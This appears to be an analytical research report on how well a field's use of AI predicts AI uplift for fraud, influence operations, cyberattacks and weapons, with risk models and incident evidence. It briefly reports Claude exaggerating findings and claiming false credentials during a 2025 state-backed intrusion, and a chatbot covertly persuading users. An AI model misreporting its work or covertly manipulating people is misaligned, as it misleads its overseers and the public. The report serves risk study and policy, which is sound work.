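### What surveys and usage records add

Surveys show that scientists use AI widely. Aiken (2026) reports in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* that 58 percent of researchers in a 2025 worldwide survey used AI tools in their work, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Only 27 percent thought they had adequate training, so many evidently started using the tools without it. This supports the idea that researchers need little know-how to use AI assistants, at least at first.

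*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 scientists with about 15 million conversations and other requests to Google's Gemini models and a list of more than 2,600 specialised models. About 47 percent of the scientists surveyed used AI intensively in their research, 31 percent used it frequently, and 7 percent used it rarely or never. Hall points out that these figures may be too high for scientists as a whole, because the researchers recruited participants through online panels, whose members may use AI more than most.

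AI assistants might spread evenly across the sciences partly because every field involves reading and writing, even fields that have never involved much calculation. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. But these scientists had chosen to enrol, so the study can't show how many of their colleagues use no assistant.

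Still, assistants have not spread quite evenly. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, computer science had the largest share of the ordinary chats, at 11.9 percent, followed by engineering at 8.4 percent and medicine at 7.7 percent. In Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, computer science accounted for 32.7 percent of the research sessions. Computer scientists make up only 4.3 percent of the world's researchers, so their field was overrepresented almost threefold in chats and more than sevenfold in Claude Code.

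The leading fields in the chats resemble those in the older counts, but medicine is also close to the top. A large field will produce many chats even if only a small share of its members use AI, so medicine's high rank may reflect its size more than how readily doctors use AI. Comparing chats with Claude Code gives better evidence, because both products come from the same company. Claude Code, which suits programmers, has spread much less evenly across fields than chat, which anyone can use.

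Among scientists who already program, the differences between fields become small. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* found that about 2.1 percent of scientists with linked profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, used Claude Code in February 2026. Economists and other social scientists had the highest rates, up to 3.4 percent, and mathematicians and environmental scientists had the lowest, at about 1.4 percent. A GitHub profile suggests that a scientist can program, so the uneven use of coding agents across the sciences may depend mostly on how many people in each field can program, which early computing probably did help to determine.

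The social sciences have a similar divide. In another Anthropic study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, economists were the most likely to use coding agents, at 39 percent. General use of AI was fairly even across career stages, genders and university ranks in the study, but use of coding agents was not. The 39 percent figure is far above the 3.4 percent from GitHub, so the results depend heavily on where researchers look. Many people who use a coding agent leave no trace of it in public code.

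AI-assisted writing has also spread in roughly the old order, at least in a few fields. Jedlička reports estimates by Liang and colleagues, who searched papers for wording typical of language models. In September 2024, up to 22 percent of computer science papers showed signs of AI assistance, compared with about 9 percent in mathematics. Statistics and physics fell in between. Computer scientists may just have heard about the assistants first, in which case their lead should shrink within a few years.

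Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists used assistants for coding, general analysis and writing, and specialised models for prediction and simulation, with little overlap. They describe the two as complements, meaning that each is more useful to someone who also has the other. For example, an assistant can write the program that prepares data for a protein model. Fields with good specialised models may therefore gain more from assistants than other fields do, even if scientists in all fields use assistants equally often.

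The gains from AI already seem to differ more between fields than access does. The scientists in the survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, but 89 percent of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that checking is much more of a burden in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, while biologists have to check a predicted protein function by making the protein and testing it in a living system.

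About 44 percent of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Laboratory robots could eventually shorten that backlog, but they are expensive and can do only a few kinds of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments robots can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that automating work with animals is much harder.

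## Why a field's use of AI and help for a wrongdoer can come apart

If experiments now delay many scientists who use AI, someone trying to misuse the same science would probably run into that obstacle even sooner. The forecast's second link, from a field's use of AI to help for a wrongdoer, depends on scientists and wrongdoers facing the same obstacles, and often they don't.

### Different work, different people

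A harmful project may need skills from several fields, whereas a scientist can specialise in one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, points out in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a biological agent is not yet a weapon, and that each later stage of development takes different expertise. Both the American and Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through. Heavy use of AI by molecular biologists is therefore evidence about only part of such a project. Fraud also has several stages. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of an online fraud forum, found more than 1,000 AI-related events, of which only 8 were in the stages where members carry out a fraud and extract the money.

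Some stages also depend on tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to make. The plant received detailed instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon without the designers working beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the site took three more years. The plant took five years in all to produce the weapon, and its version differed from the original.

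Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have skills they may not know they are using. A team can know things together that no member knows alone, and may lose that knowledge when it splits up. Organisations have habits that help or hinder learning, and the secrecy of a covert programme usually hinders it. An AI assistant can supply instructions, but a novice may be unable to tell when they are wrong. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concluded from the American and Soviet programmes that gathering information and expertise does not guarantee success.

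Stepnogorsk is good evidence that written instructions may not be enough even for professionals with government support. It is weaker evidence about a lone attacker today, who might attempt something much smaller with newer equipment. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI could make tacit knowledge less of a barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 50 experts, mentions that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

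Scientists usually want to discover something new, while most wrongdoers would settle for repeating what has already worked. A model that proposes thousands of new molecules may therefore transform a chemist's work but do little for someone who cannot make a known one. Even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily become expertise in weapons, according to a summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work from George Mason University (2024).

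Finally, developers can give scientists access that they deny to strangers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found encouraging evidence that such restrictions have real effects. They should work best where a harmful request looks unusual. A question about a dangerous pathogen may stand out, but a swindler's request for a persuasive letter looks much like a salesperson's. Restrictions also become less effective once anyone can download similar models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones.

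### Digital share

We can estimate how much physical work limits AI's ability to speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 90 of them are spent on work that can be done entirely on a computer. If AI makes that work ten times faster, it takes 9 days. The 10 days of physical work don't change, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. If only 20 of the 100 days are computer work, AI cuts them to 2, and the project still takes 82 days, which is only about 1.2 times faster.

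The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the digital share and s is how many times faster AI makes the digital steps. Digital share usually means the fraction of steps that are digital, but f must be the fraction of time spent on those steps. The two are equal only if all steps take equally long.

If nothing else changes, the physical steps limit how much time better AI can save. Even if the digital steps took no time at all, the first project would go 10 times faster and the second only 1.25 times, saving at most 20 days out of 100. Raising the digital share of the work can save more time. If a laboratory robot or an outside supplier took over half of the second project's 80 physical days and did that work ten times faster too, the project would take 46 days instead of 82.

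Digital share might be an alternative to calculation intensity for predicting where AI will help wrongdoers. Nobody seems to have measured it for the six domains, but a rough order is easy to guess. Influence operations and network intrusions happen almost entirely on computers. So does most fraud, although someone still has to collect the money. Chemical and biological weapons need materials and laboratory work, and nuclear weapons and missiles need industrial plants as well. Kapoor and Narayanan describe enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around.

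The two predictors differ most for nuclear weapons and missiles, which rank high by calculation intensity although calculation is a small part of building either one. Goodman and colleagues' work suggests that slow computers did not stop most countries from building a bomb. If so, faster calculation would not help those countries much.

A rough guess about digital share is easy to adjust once we know which crimes came first, so a fair test would have several people estimate the shares before seeing any evidence of misuse. The formula also covers only how long a project takes, because it assumes that the person can eventually finish every step.

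### One hard step

Someone may never finish a step at all. If a project has n steps and success at one does not affect the others, the chance of completing it is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a person has a 90 percent chance of success at each of four steps and a 5 percent chance at a fifth. The chance of completing all five is about 3.3 percent. An AI model that made the four easier steps certain would raise this to only 5 percent. A second model that raised the chance at the hard step to 50 percent, without helping with the others, would raise it to about 33 percent. A test that covered only the four easier steps would show impressive results for the first model and no benefit from the second.

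People can also fail at a procedure even when they would probably complete each step. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a procedure with 14 hard steps and a 3 percent chance of error at each, a rate taken from surgery. Someone would complete all 14 about 65 percent of the time. With four steps and a 30 percent chance of failure at each, the chance of completing them all is about 24 percent.

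Multiplying the average chances of success at each step tends to give too low an estimate, as Righetti points out, because a person who succeeds at one step is probably more capable than average and so more likely to succeed at the next. Suppose half of a group has a 95 percent chance at each of four steps and the other half has 45 percent. About 43 percent of the group will finish, nearly all of them from the capable half, but multiplying the average chance of 70 percent across the four steps gives only 24 percent. The most able people in a group may therefore matter more to a forecast of misuse than its average member.

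### A model of bioterrorism

Righetti's report, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, turns this kind of product into an estimate of risk. It covers one danger, in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The model multiplies six parameters:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

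A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for equipment. L is the share who could make the virus under good laboratory conditions. O is the share of those who could also make it in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials and avoid the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

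Righetti rates the evidence for A and D as high, for O as medium, and for L, R and E as low. The evidence for A comes mostly from statistics on education and wealth, and the evidence for D comes from natural pandemics. The evidence for O draws on past terrorist plots and a study of elaborate heists. Righetti estimated R partly by comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents. For several parameters, Righetti also used a survey of 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong records.

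The table gives Righetti's central estimates without help from future AI. The last row multiplies them together, with E at 20 percent.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Real-world success (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
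| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.005% |

The total chance is about 0.15 percent a year, and biology PhDs account for roughly three quarters of it. There are far fewer of them than people in the other groups, but they are much more likely to succeed, and Righetti also judges them more likely to try. The report gives O for novices as 50 percent in the text but 26 percent in the detailed tables. Using 50 percent would raise the total only to about 0.19 percent.

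Righetti then supposes that a future AI system lets an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make the virus, and also helps them plan. In this scenario, L doubles for the PhDs and rises to 1 percent for other people, and everyone except the PhDs becomes twice as likely to try. The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05 percent a year, because the people who gain the most ability are less inclined to use it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the PhDs' share of the risk falls to about a fifth.

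The scenario changes several parameters at once, and changing only one would have a much smaller effect. If L rose tenfold for the graduates and nothing else changed, the total risk would nearly triple.

In the model, Righetti also connects speed with success by assuming that each time a project takes twice as long, half as many people stick with it. Of those who put in at least a month, about 8 percent would last a year. Making a project faster would then raise the number who finish by the same factor. In a year-long project that is 20 percent digital, AI that speeds up the digital steps tenfold would raise the share who finish from 8 to about 10 percent. If the project were 90 percent digital, the share would reach about 42 percent. Because most novices give up early, Righetti concludes that AI would have to help them succeed within three to six months to make a large difference.

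Eleven reviewers (six specialists and five forecasters) made their own estimates. Their median estimate was that the annual risk would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. This was close to Righetti's estimate, but they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first. Some of their ranges for individual parameters did not overlap. Righetti's own 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to about 13 percent a year, a roughly 85-fold difference. No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so these estimates can't be checked against a real case. The model also leaves out states, larger groups and diseases that do not spread between people.

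It is more useful for showing where people disagree. The specialists Righetti interviewed ranged from those who thought even someone with a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty to those who thought most novices could succeed with online help. Controlled trials with novices can narrow that disagreement about L. Biologists' use of AI is also relevant to L, and perhaps to E, but it hardly helps in estimating how many people want to start an epidemic.

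### Approvals and errors

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to change society slowly even if models improve quickly. They had earlier reviewed about 50 ways that institutions use predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Institutions have good reasons for caution. A tool for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

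In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Criminals can be bolder still, because they don't need approval from an ethics board and fear the police more than any regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They write that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption, and they base their argument about misuse on whether AI helps attackers more than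 defenders. A field's published use of AI may therefore lag behind misuse, because scientists have to wait for approvals that wrongdoers ignore.

How well a wrongdoer can tolerate errors depends on how much each failure sets them back. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, someone who can try 500 times has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who can try only twice has about a 2 percent chance. A swindler can send 500 bad letters in an afternoon and lose almost nothing. A failed laboratory procedure may use up months of work and scarce materials, or injure the person doing it. Ignoring errors is therefore an advantage in fraud, influence operations and attacks that try many networks, but it hardly helps in building a weapon.

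Criminals also face delays. Hughes and colleagues compare cybercrime groups to small start-ups that lack outside investors, reliable ways of sharing information, and protection from predatory competitors. Many struggle with dull work such as administration, customer management and getting the money out, which better code does not necessarily solve. On the fraud forum in *All the Pieces Matter!*, AI first came up in discussions of carrying out frauds 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in discussions of extracting money after 27 months. Those are long delays for people who don't need anyone's approval, though forum posts measure talk more than use, and successful thieves may keep quiet.

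### What misuse can borrow from a field

The best argument for the second link is that scientists who use AI heavily produce data and tools that others can use, and train people to use them. Cybercrime fits this argument well. According to Hughes and colleagues, new kinds of attack come mostly from academics, security companies and governments, and criminals adapt them later, because the criminal underground has little money or skill for research. If so, heavy use of AI by security researchers should be a fairly good sign of what criminals will have next, even if the criminals do nothing inventive with AI themselves.

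Biology has a similar supply of tools. In an interview about AI and biological weapons, Richard Moulange told the podcast 80,000 Hours that researchers had used AI to design working genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked better than the best natural ones known. This could help medicine, and it came from a field with large shared databases and many people trained to use them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also lower barriers to harmful experiments.

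Specialised AI tools mostly help people who already have training. Experts at the Federation's meeting said that general models may open biology to more people, while specialised tools may extend what sophisticated users can do. A field's use of specialised models should therefore better predict how much AI helps experts do harm than how much it helps novices. Experts have been suspected of attacks before, including the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins in the 2001 anthrax letter case. If Righetti is right that people with biology PhDs account for most of the present risk from lone attackers, the link between a field's AI use and help for wrongdoers may be strongest for the people who are most dangerous now.

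Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs that find software flaws automatically have been free for years and have far outperformed unaided people. Attackers could use these programs, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders had more money to develop them and better access to the systems they were testing.

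## Evidence of uplift in fraud, influence operations and cyberattacks

Fraud, influence operations and cyberattacks probably have the largest digital shares of the six domains. Investigators have caught wrongdoers using AI in all three, but there is far less evidence about how much AI helped them. The table gives the date when each level of evidence first became reasonably strong. These dates are judgements, and they refer to when the evidence was published, which may be well after the misuse began.

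| Level of evidence | Fraud | Influence operations | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Rarely useful | Rarely useful | 2025 |
| Controlled trials with people | December 2024 | 2024 | 2026, on a small scale |
| Observed use by wrongdoers | Early 2024 | May 2024 | January 2024 |
| Harm attributed to that use | Early 2024 | Not yet | November 2025 |

A test without people can't measure whether a message persuades anyone, so researchers who study fraud and influence mostly go straight to experiments.

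### Fraud

Scams depend on persuasion, which psychology and marketing study. The social sciences adopted computers later than the physical sciences, so a forecast based on that order would not have placed fraud among the first harms AI would help people commit. E-mail had already made victims easy to reach, but writing a believable message still took time and some skill. Language models can now do much of that writing.

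Phishing means tricking someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing does so with a message tailored to one person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested emails on 101 people in four groups and counted how many clicked the link. Twelve percent clicked in generic phishing emails, compared with 54 percent in emails by human experts, 54 percent in emails that AI produced without help, and 56 percent in AI emails that a person could correct.

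These results imply that AI helps novices much more than experts. If a novice would otherwise send something like the generic email, AI raises the chance of a click by 42 percentage points. An expert gains at most two points, although AI also saves the work of researching and writing to each target. The margins of error are wide because each group had only about 25 people. The novice's gain could plausibly be from 19 to 65 points, and the AI emails could have been up to 28 points better or worse than the experts'.

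Later phishing studies are more useful for understanding why the messages work than for measuring uplift. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants rated AI-written messages 1,436 times and chose to open the link 36.9 percent of the time. On a 100-point scale, they rated the most personal messages 7.6 points more convincing than the least personal. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also found that people were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal. But *Engineered Persuasion* compared AI messages only with each other, and people who rate emails for a researcher may behave differently when they read their own.

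Fraudsters can also use AI to copy voices and faces. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. In 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes reported that the head of a British energy company had sent thieves about $243,000 after a call from someone who sounded like the parent company's chief executive. The insurer believed that the thieves had used AI, but nobody proved it. There is stronger evidence in a case that the Hong Kong police described in early 2024, in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues. An earlier message had made the employee suspicious, but the call reassured them, which is good reason to think that the fraud depended on AI.

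Nobody has reliable totals for the money that AI has helped people steal. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI has very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, but they also warn that embarrassed victims often stay silent. The number of recorded cases depends on more than the number of crimes:

C = N × r × a

Here N is the number of frauds that involve AI, r is the share that victims report, and a is the share of those reports in which someone recognises AI. If there are 10,000 such frauds, victims report 20 percent, and investigators recognise AI in 5 percent of the reports, the record will contain 100 cases. If investigators learn to recognise AI in 15 percent, the record will grow to 300 cases even if the number of frauds stays the same. Cloned voices also make better news stories than well-written emails, so databases that rely on news reports probably undercount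 the emails.

AI may also make fraudsters much more persuasive without increasing theft as much, because they still have to get the money out. *All the Pieces Matter!* found little sign of AI use at that stage.

### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised campaign, usually covert, to change what people believe or do. It depends on persuasion as much as fraud does, but the experiments on it are much larger. Researchers typically measure how far people agree with a statement after reading an argument about it or discussing it with someone. Bengio and colleagues summarise three experiments that tested both AI and human persuaders. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

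| Experiment | Participants | Change with AI | Change with human persuaders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Propaganda articles | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Written messages about policy | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Conversations about trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |

The human-written propaganda came from real covert campaigns, so the AI articles were about as persuasive as what propagandists already had. For articles, AI mostly helps propagandists write more of them, more cheaply. The uplift may be larger for conversation, because few campaigns could afford to have a person argue with every reader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed British policy by text with either an AI model or a human. The AI was more persuasive than human experts, and the human persuaders included elite debaters with cash incentives and time to prepare.

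*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes models persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the person. Anyone can write instructions, but training a model to persuade takes technical skill, so an organised group may gain more than an individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, though inaccuracy may not matter to a propagandist.

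Participants in such experiments pay attention to the argument because a researcher has asked them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) comes closer to ordinary life. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly tried to change its users' opinions about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The researchers also tested a single open conversation on the subject and expressed the effects in standard deviations:

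d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / s

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the average opinions of people who did and did not receive the persuasion, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions vary. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Since s is about 1.36, d is 0.36. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect, or roughly 0.05 points, even though the researchers chose a subject that would come up often. Experiments with attentive participants may therefore greatly overstate what a covert campaign could achieve.

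States and political groups use AI in influence operations. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert operations that were using its models, and that none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined articles from CopyCop, a network of pro-Russian websites that imitate news outlets. Some of the articles still contained instructions to the AI model, unusually direct evidence of how they were produced. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video to exaggerate Iran's military strength during the 2025–2026 conflict with the United States and Israel.

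It is much harder to show that these campaigns changed anyone's mind. Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media is also classified as AI-generated. That figure is probably too low, because people often can't recognise AI text. In one study they cite, participants took a model for a human 77 percent of the time after a five-minute conversation. But even a much higher share would not show that people believed the content. Getting people to see the content often costs more than producing it, and AI does less to reduce that cost. Nobody appears to have confidently traced a change in public opinion or an election result to AI, so influence operations have not reached the fourth level.

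### Tests and trials of hacking

Cyberattacks consist entirely of computing, so a forecaster would expect them to be among the first harms AI helps people do, although no measure of prewar calculation applies to them. They also suit automated testing, because a program can check whether a model has found a flaw or broken into a practice system. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, AI systems found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that nobody had planted.

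Other results from the same year were less impressive. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that placed in the top 3 percent of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. They add that most tests cover isolated skills, and that success at finding flaws in source code doesn't reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker can't see. Models have improved since, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models has changed the risks for every organisation.

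Trials with people are scarce and small. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one systems engineer with no hacking experience, who solved four of five contest challenges with an AI agent. One person is too few to measure uplift, and a systems engineer is not a typical novice. *Beyond Automation* (2026) is closer to a proper trial. Researchers paired 40 people by their experience in security testing, then randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to test identical copies of a network. An agent working alone failed to get a foothold on any machine inside the network, so getting further into it still seemed to require a person.

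### The espionage campaign of 2025

In January 2024, the NCSC judged that attackers of all kinds, from states to unskilled criminals, were already using AI to some degree. Most of the uses AI companies described over the next year or so were forms of assistance, such as studying published flaws or writing parts of a hacking tool.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a cyberattack campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only at critical decisions.

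If people did 10 to 20 percent of the work and their labour was the only limit, Amdahl's law implies that the same staff could have run five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to check Claude's results. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

The campaign is good evidence of uplift for experts. The group could choose valuable targets, build a system around the model and judge the results, so the case does not show that a novice could have done the same. Anthropic could see the campaign only because the group used the company's service instead of a downloaded model.

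### The attacks of autumn 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. By the autumn, attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs designed for authorised security testing that turn a goal stated in ordinary words into tasks for AI agents. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that by November the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had dealt with such attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. In some Canadian incidents, attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

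Other governments reported similar attacks. On 3 November the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four had succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, blamed AI for helping attackers who struck the Department for Work and Pensions in November (Kobie, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, 2026).

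These attacks mostly fit a forecast the NCSC made in May 2025. The agency expected AI to improve existing methods through 2027 more than it created new ones, and expected most attackers to use ready-made models (IT Pro, *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*). In November 2026 it reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but found that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). There may be exceptions, since Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had apparently used one of the frameworks to find a previously unknown flaw while breaking into several Asian universities.

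Attackers can do much more harm with existing methods by trying more targets. Suppose 2 percent of organisations have left a known weakness open. An attacker who checks 50 organisations a month will find one vulnerable organisation on average, while one who checks 1,000 will find 20. The chance of success against each organisation is the same, so a test of skill on a single target would miss the increase.

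The evidence about who gained most is mixed. According to the FBI, one framework lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. That would be a large uplift for novices, and the NCSC had expected AI to help unskilled criminals since 2024. But *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests when it issued a further warning on 5 December. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the attackers were novices. The evidence for skilled users is more specific, because Microsoft has seen prominent Chinese state-backed groups using the same framework. If government hackers also choose a tool to save time, its popularity with criminals is weak evidence that the criminals needed it.

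### What the incident counts can support

The best-known figures come from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance companies, reported in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Many of the companies estimated that breaches rose by 30 to 100 percent in October 2026. Seven gave exact comparisons of their October cases with those of a year earlier, ranging from no change to a tripling, with a median rise of 41 percent.

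Several biases affect these figures, in different directions. Counts of requests for help may include the same victim several times, because a victim turned away by one firm may call others. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Counts of cases that firms took on can be too low, because they can't rise once all the staff are busy. Security companies also have a commercial interest in alarming news, although two of those surveyed reported no increase. And the figures cover all breaches, so they don't show how many involved AI.

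The type of breach is more informative than the total number. Cases at Rapid7, another of the companies, rose by 41 percent while the number of severe ones stayed level. We would expect this pattern if AI mainly let attackers make more attempts against poorly defended targets. But this is only one company's experience, and several governments have reported serious breaches.

The largest theft of the period, $6.3 billion taken from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, is a poor example of harm from AI, though some news coverage grouped it with AI-driven attacks. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company blamed North Korean hackers, who it said had used fake job interviews and malicious software over several months. North Korea denied responsibility. The hackers also compromised Binance's internal AI tools, but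 that is different from using AI to carry out the attack, and Binance's account does not establish that AI made the theft easier. Counting the theft as AI harm would put losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks far above what the evidence supports.

Cyberattacks still reach the fourth level without the evidence from Binance. In the 2025 campaign, a group broke into real organisations using AI for most of the work, and Switzerland has confirmed successful attacks by AI agents. Nobody has a good estimate of how much damage would have occurred without AI.

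### Attack and defence

Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and their discoveries can cause disruption before anyone fixes them. On 21 October 2026 European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The owners of a large system may have to repair and test every part of it to keep out an attacker who needs only one unrepaired flaw.

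David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical sectors also lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which makes the tools harder to adopt. These problems weaken Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that defenders will benefit most from automating the search for software flaws, at least for now. Attackers can also get around AI companies' restrictions by using cheap open models or buying access from illegal resellers.

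The current frameworks generate a lot of suspicious activity, so defenders who monitor their networks well can detect them fairly easily, although future versions may generate less. The NCSC also believes that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly every AI-assisted attack it has seen.

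## Evidence of uplift in biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and missiles

Unlike a phishing email, a weapon requires materials, equipment and people who can build it. Researchers can't safely test whether AI helps people build one, so most evidence about AI and weapons concerns plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory work. The table uses the same four levels of evidence as for fraud, influence operations and cyberattacks. Dates are again publication dates, and the date given for trials is that of the first reasonably good one, whatever its result.

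| Level of evidence | Biology | Chemistry | Nuclear weapons | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 2025 | Little public evidence | Little public evidence | September 2026, few details |
| Controlled trials with people | February 2026 | July 2026, planning only | July 2026, smuggling only | None known |
| Observed use by wrongdoers | Unclear | None known | None known | September 2026 |
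| Harm attributed to that use | None known | None known | None known | None known |

### Trials in biology

RAND published one of the first controlled trials in 2024. Teams planned a biological attack, and RAND randomly chose which could use a language model as well as the internet. According to Gupta and colleagues, the two groups' plans were similarly viable (p = 0.64). But with only 15 teams, even an equal split between the two conditions would have let the trial reliably detect only a very large improvement, of about one and a half standard deviations. The models also dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

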